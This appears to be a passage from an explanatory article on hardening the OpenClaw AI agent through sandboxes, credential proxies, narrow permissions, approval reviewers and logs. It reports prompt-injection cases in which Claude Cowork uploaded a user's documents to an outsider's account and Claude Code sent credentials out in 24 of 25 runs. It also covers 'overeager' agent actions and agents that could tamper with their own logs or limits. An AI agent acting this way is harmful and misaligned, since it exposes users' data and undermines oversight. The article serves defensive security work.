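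The most worrying results concerned settings. *Anthropic set Claude on 25 open-source projects and it found 493 flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude listed more than 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of which affected a security control. It found 162 security-sensitive combinations that the software accepted without a warning, and 94 of them (58 per cent) switched a control off. In one conflict that had been in the software for 21 years, one setting required every client to prove its identity to a server with a certificate, but a second setting, meant only to delay that check, cancelled it.

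Claude examined code in C, C++, Java, PHP and Python, so the 25 projects probably didn't include OpenClaw, which is mainly written in TypeScript. But OpenClaw's protections also come from several layers of settings, and an operator can easily misjudge how they combine. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends checking the combined policy after a change, using commands that display it.

The order of checks matters as much as the amount of code. OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, contained about 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new type of digital signature. Strangers could reach this code even if an administrator had disallowed that signature type, because OpenSSH processed the key before checking whether it was permitted. Version 10.5 checks permission first, though Claude then found two gaps in the new arrangement.

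Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its own coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported flaws in which the agent processed a folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by having the agent wait to process those settings until the user had answered.

OpenClaw's maintainers have concentrated on dependencies, the packages from other developers that a program includes. Vincent Koc told GitHub that attacks on other projects' packages had led the team to review its own dependencies and reduce the number in the core. Making plugins optional has a similar benefit. People who never installed the voice-call plugin, for example, were safe from forged telephone events sent to it. Plugins still run inside the gateway's process, so people who install them get no extra isolation.

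### Sandboxes, accounts and separate machines

In July, OpenClaw listed three independent settings for its sandbox. One, the mode, can be off, on for every session except the main one, or on for all sessions. Another, the scope, determines whether each session has its own sandbox, each agent has its own, or everything shares one. Giving each session its own sandbox keeps files from one conversation out of the next, but it also makes it harder for an agent to continue work from an earlier session.

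The third setting is the backend, the system that provides the sandbox. Docker runs the sandbox on the operator's machine and gives it no network connection by default. SSH sends commands to a remote machine, where network access depends on that machine's configuration. An operator who switches from Docker to SSH therefore no longer runs the commands on their own computer, but may lose the network restriction without noticing. OpenClaw also supports OpenShell for managed remote sandboxes.

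Running the agent under a separate user account on the same computer is simpler. The operating system then blocks the agent from reading the operator's private files. The block also applies to the gateway, which runs outside OpenClaw's own sandbox. A separate machine protects the private files better because they aren't stored on it. The *OpenClaw Security Engineer's Cheat Sheet* (2026), from the software security company Semgrep, recommends a dedicated virtual machine or cloud computer with as few stored credentials as possible.

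None of this protects the accounts the operator connects. An agent on an empty machine can still delete every message in a mailbox if its credential allows it.

A well-trained model cannot replace these limits either. Anthropic reports that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a prompt-injection benchmark when the attacker had one attempt. When the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted each one to the earlier results, the rate rose to between 5 and 6 per cent.

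An internal exercise in February 2026 went much worse. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs. The benchmark measures resistance to text from outsiders, but these instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have prevented this. That seems right, although the exercise didn't test those limits.

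### OpenShell and NemoClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is an open-source set-up that runs OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox with stricter settings. NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) lists what it adds:

- it keeps sensitive environment variables on the host from reaching the sandbox;
- it leaves out compilers and a common tool for probing networks;
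- it makes the agent's home folder read-only and its OpenClaw configuration unchangeable;
- it confines writing to a few data and temporary folders.

The locked configuration is particularly useful because a manipulated model can't loosen its own restrictions for the next session, but the agent also can't change its settings when the operator asks.

NemoClaw also starts with a list of permitted network destinations. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the list in April covered NVIDIA's and Anthropic's models, GitHub, OpenClaw's own sites, a package registry and Telegram. If the agent tries to reach anything else, OpenShell blocks the request and the operator decides whether to allow it.

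A network filter blocks connections to unknown servers, but several permitted services accept messages or files from anyone with an account. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which had to be able to contact Anthropic's own service. A researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload a user's documents to somebody else's account on that service. The filter had checked only the destination. It now also requires the current session's credential.

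Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything a program can do there. By that standard, NemoClaw's list is fairly permissive, and an operator who doesn't need GitHub or Telegram should remove them.

In *AutoRedClaw*, attacks on NemoClaw succeeded more than half the time on average despite its sandbox. A sandbox limits what a manipulated model can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to manipulate.

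### fs-safe and Proxyline

OpenClaw's file and network guards work inside the program. The fs-safe library mainly helps prevent accidental mistakes, such as a plugin writing outside its folder when it carelessly unpacks an archive. OpenClaw states that fs-safe "is not a sandbox". A separate user account or a container restricts every program run under that account or inside that container, including programs that don't use fs-safe.

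Proxyline, which routes OpenClaw's requests through a proxy, has no rules about which destinations to refuse. The operator has to set those in the proxy, and Proxyline adds little protection if the proxy allows everything. OpenClaw includes a test that requests one public site and one address on the local machine, then reports whether the proxy allowed the first and refused the second. A sandbox with no network connection also stops traffic from programs that bypass Proxyline, but tasks that need the internet can't run in it.

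Anthropic's experience suggests that established isolation software deserves more trust than newly written guards. Its established isolation software held up, while the part that failed in Cowork was a filter the company had written itself. fs-safe and Proxyline are also new, so an operator should use them in addition to a container or separate account.

### Credentials the agent can use without reading

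Limiting an agent's authority starts with its credentials. OpenClaw's configuration can hold a reference to where a password or key is stored, in place of the password or key itself. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* lists four kinds of source: environment variables, files, an outside program and OpenClaw's own store. The outside program can be a password manager such as 1Password or Bitwarden. References are optional, and plain passwords in the configuration still work.

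A secret reference keeps the secret out of configuration files and some of the text the model sees, but it doesn't protect the secret if an old copy remains in a file the agent can open. OpenClaw therefore advises operators to consider the switch to references complete only after they have removed old copies, run the secrets audit with no findings, and used operating-system isolation or something similar to protect any credentials that references can't cover.

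The secret egress proxy gives a program started by the agent a meaningless placeholder instead of the real credential. The gateway replaces the placeholder with the credential as the request leaves for its intended destination, so the program can use the credential without receiving it. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes this feature as off by default. Hermes Agent has an optional equivalent for tools in Docker containers.

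| Arrangement | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|
| Password in a configuration file | Read it with any tool that can open the file |
| Reference to OpenClaw's store | Read the store's database if its tools can reach that file |
| Reference to an outside password manager | Read any copy left on disk, or any value passed to a program it controls |
| Egress proxy and a working sandbox | Use the credential at its permitted destination |

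The last arrangement prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse. If a mail key allows sending, a manipulated agent can still send mail through the proxy. The sandbox also matters because the real credential is stored in a database on the host. According to OpenClaw, neither its proxy nor Hermes Agent's can substitute for isolating processes and networks.

### Narrow permissions, and when they end

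Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenClaw has become fairly strict about shell commands. A one-time approval covers only the exact command approved. If the operator closes or cancels the agent's turn while a request from a paired device is waiting for approval, OpenClaw ignores any later answer. "Always allow" saves a permission for the same command with the same arguments in the same folder.

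Permissions for tools on MCP servers are broader. OpenClaw ties a saved grant to one agent, one server and one tool, but the grant covers any arguments. A grant for a tool that sends email therefore covers every recipient and every message. An operator might reasonably save a grant for looking up the weather and still want to approve each email.

An expiry date would help with permissions that people forget. Claude Cowork does something similar by giving its virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's main credentials. Expiry also has to apply to tasks already under way. Trail of Bits found that failure to do this was one of the weaknesses in OpenClaw when it audited the software.

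### Approvals and the problem of too many prompts

Approval prompts protect users only if they read them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also says that users paid less attention as they saw more prompts. OpenClaw describes the same habit among its users, some of whom turn prompts off after a few minutes so that work can continue.

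One remedy is to require permission for fewer actions. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allowed writing in the project folder and blocked the network by default, the number of permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. Users would then have a better chance of reading each one.

OpenClaw's auto mode takes a different approach, with a reviewing model between the fixed rules and the person. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* announced it as an option for commands on the host. ("YOLO" is the project's name for running without prompts.) In the current version, a command goes through these steps:

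1. If the allowlist or another fixed rule permits the command, it runs.
2. Otherwise, the reviewer may allow it once if the risk is low or medium, refuse it and give the agent a reason, or pass it to a person.
3. A person also decides if the review fails, or if the reviewer has refused three commands in a row on the gateway's machine.
4. If nobody is available to answer, OpenClaw refuses by default.

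The reviewer could originally allow only low-risk commands, and everything else went to a person. The newer version should interrupt people less often, but it relies more on the reviewer's judgement. Operators can choose a stronger model for the reviewer than for the agent, which helps people who run a small model on their own computer.

In the launch version, the reviewer sees the command, its arguments and folder, the names of environment variables, the host, and OpenClaw's analysis of the command, but not the operator's request. It can therefore recognise that deleting a folder is dangerous, but it has little basis for judging whether the operator wanted the folder deleted. OpenClaw is experimenting with approvals that take the task into account.

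Other agents use similar reviewers. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that the reviewer in Codex, the company's coding agent, replaces the person only for actions that already needed approval and doesn't expand the sandbox. On an OpenClaw host without a sandbox, an approved command can reach everything that the user account running it can.

The only published accuracy figure here comes from Anthropic, whose auto mode for Claude Code catches about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, before they happen. The figure doesn't measure protection against attackers. OpenClaw's reviewer is a different system and could do better or worse.

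### What logs can show

Logs help an operator work out what happened in an attack and what to repair, though they don't stop it. OpenClaw can record when each saved command permission was last used. A proxy can show which sites the agent contacted and which connections the proxy blocked. OpenClaw's guide to suspected break-ins covers containing the damage, replacing credentials, auditing the system and collecting evidence.

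A harmful action can look normal in the log if the software permitted it. For example, if injected text leads an agent to send a document through an approved service, the log shows a successful request from an authorised account. An operator may recognise the problem only by comparing the log with what they asked the agent to do.

Isolation can also hide evidence. Companies that tested Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. An agent with write access to its own logs could alter them, so it is safer to keep a copy of the logs, or the proxy's records, somewhere the agent can't write.

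Logs can expose secrets, so Semgrep advises operators to keep OpenClaw's redaction of sensitive tool output turned on. Logs can also pass hostile text to the people or agents who read them. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the harmful prompt in Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

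### An agent that summarises email

Suppose Maria wants a summary of her overnight email on Telegram each morning. The agent needs much less access than a general assistant:

| Access | Needed? | How to provide or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the inbox | Yes | A credential that permits reading only |
| Contacting the language model | Yes | The gateway does this |
| Messaging Maria | Yes | Her Telegram account only |
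| Sending, moving or deleting email | No | The read-only credential refuses |
| Changing files | No | A read-only session |
| Running commands | Usually not | A read-only session, or one permitted command |
| Browsing the web | No | Deny the tool |
| Personal files and other accounts | No | A separate user account or machine |

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that a read-only session leaves out the tools for writing and editing files and refuses shell commands. This applies only to OpenClaw's own tools, so anyone who runs the agent through a program with separate tools, such as Codex, has to restrict those as well.

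If her mail program works only from the command line, she can allowlist it with the exact arguments for reading new messages and remove any broader rule for the same program. Her sandbox will then need to connect only to the mail server.

With these limits, a hostile email can't make the agent forward Maria's inbox, install a program or delete messages. It can still distort the summary. Injected text might cause the model to leave out a warning from her bank or present a scam as urgent. No sandbox prevents this, because she has allowed the agent to write summaries, so she should open important messages herself. The model's supplier also receives the text of her email unless the model runs on her own computer.

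If Maria later wants help with replies and her mail service offers a permission to save drafts without sending them, she can grant the agent that permission and send the replies herself.

### The same agent in a team

Now suppose Maria and four colleagues connect all five inboxes to one agent. Each credential is still read-only, but anyone who can message the agent may be able to ask about someone else's mail, so the risk now comes from colleagues as well as strangers.

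OpenClaw's official guidance, *Security*, still recommends separate gateways, each with its own credentials, for people who don't trust each other. OpenClaw also advises organisations that host it for several customers to give each customer an isolated gateway. Teams are probably tempted to share because several gateways take more work to update than one.

Sharing the agent is more reasonable if it reads only a support mailbox that all five colleagues can already open, because it then reveals nothing new to them. Auth0, which sells login software, similarly advises people to keep personal agents out of group chats and use a separate work agent with no access to personal accounts, files or memory.

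OpenClaw's guidance for the machine itself is conventional. It recommends full-disk encryption, a dedicated user account if other people use the computer, and file permissions that keep those people out of OpenClaw's data. Operators should go through the project's checklist for exposed gateways before opening remote access.

Anthropic also advises developers whose programs listen for connections from the same computer to treat those connections as cautiously as ones from the internet. The ClawJacked vulnerability in OpenClaw showed the same need. Anthropic advises companies to test unreviewed tools with invented data first, because the supplier of a remote tool can change it after approval.

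### The dispute over defaults

Most of these protections help only if somebody turns them on. OpenClaw 2.0 made this a bigger issue in August 2026 because it simplified installation and postponed the complicated settings. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, reports two main criticisms, that the release left its new sandbox for untrusted code turned off and that it stored secrets unencrypted.

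The maintainers answer that a safe default depends on what people use the agent for, and they point to the complaints that tighter limits caused. The auto mode announcement promised to protect people "without taking away operator choice". A sandbox enabled by default would interfere with many ordinary requests, such as tidying the Downloads folder.

The complaint about encryption is accurate, but it is easy to overestimate how much encryption would help. In September, OpenClaw confirmed that its store was unencrypted and relied on file permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, rates OpenClaw's storage of credentials in plain text as a critical threat. Encryption would protect a copied database or a stolen backup. It would do less against a manipulated agent with a shell, because a gateway that starts unattended needs access to the decryption key, and the agent may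 be able to get the key too. An outside password manager or a separate user account protects better against that danger.

OpenClaw's defaults have changed only slightly. In April, it ran commands that needed approval even if nobody could answer, but by late November it refused them. This is a clear improvement, but it mainly helps people who had already turned prompts on, because commands on the host still run without prompts by default. Auto mode is also still optional.

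Anthropic has gone further by making reviewed actions the default in Claude Code on several plans, as announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The agent falls back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A widely used agent can therefore have a reviewer by default, but this would be harder for OpenClaw. Its users choose and pay for their own models, some of which may be too weak to review commands well, and many leave the agent working when nobody is there to answer a question.

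The maintainers are probably right that no single setting suits everyone, but their argument depends on people knowing which setting they have. That is doubtful, since even Semgrep, in a guide for security engineers, wrote that the defaults provide "some sandboxing". During installation, OpenClaw could ask whether the agent will read email or web pages, or take messages from other people, and suggest auto mode or a sandbox if so. Operators could still let the agent run commands without prompting them, but they would be choosing to do so.
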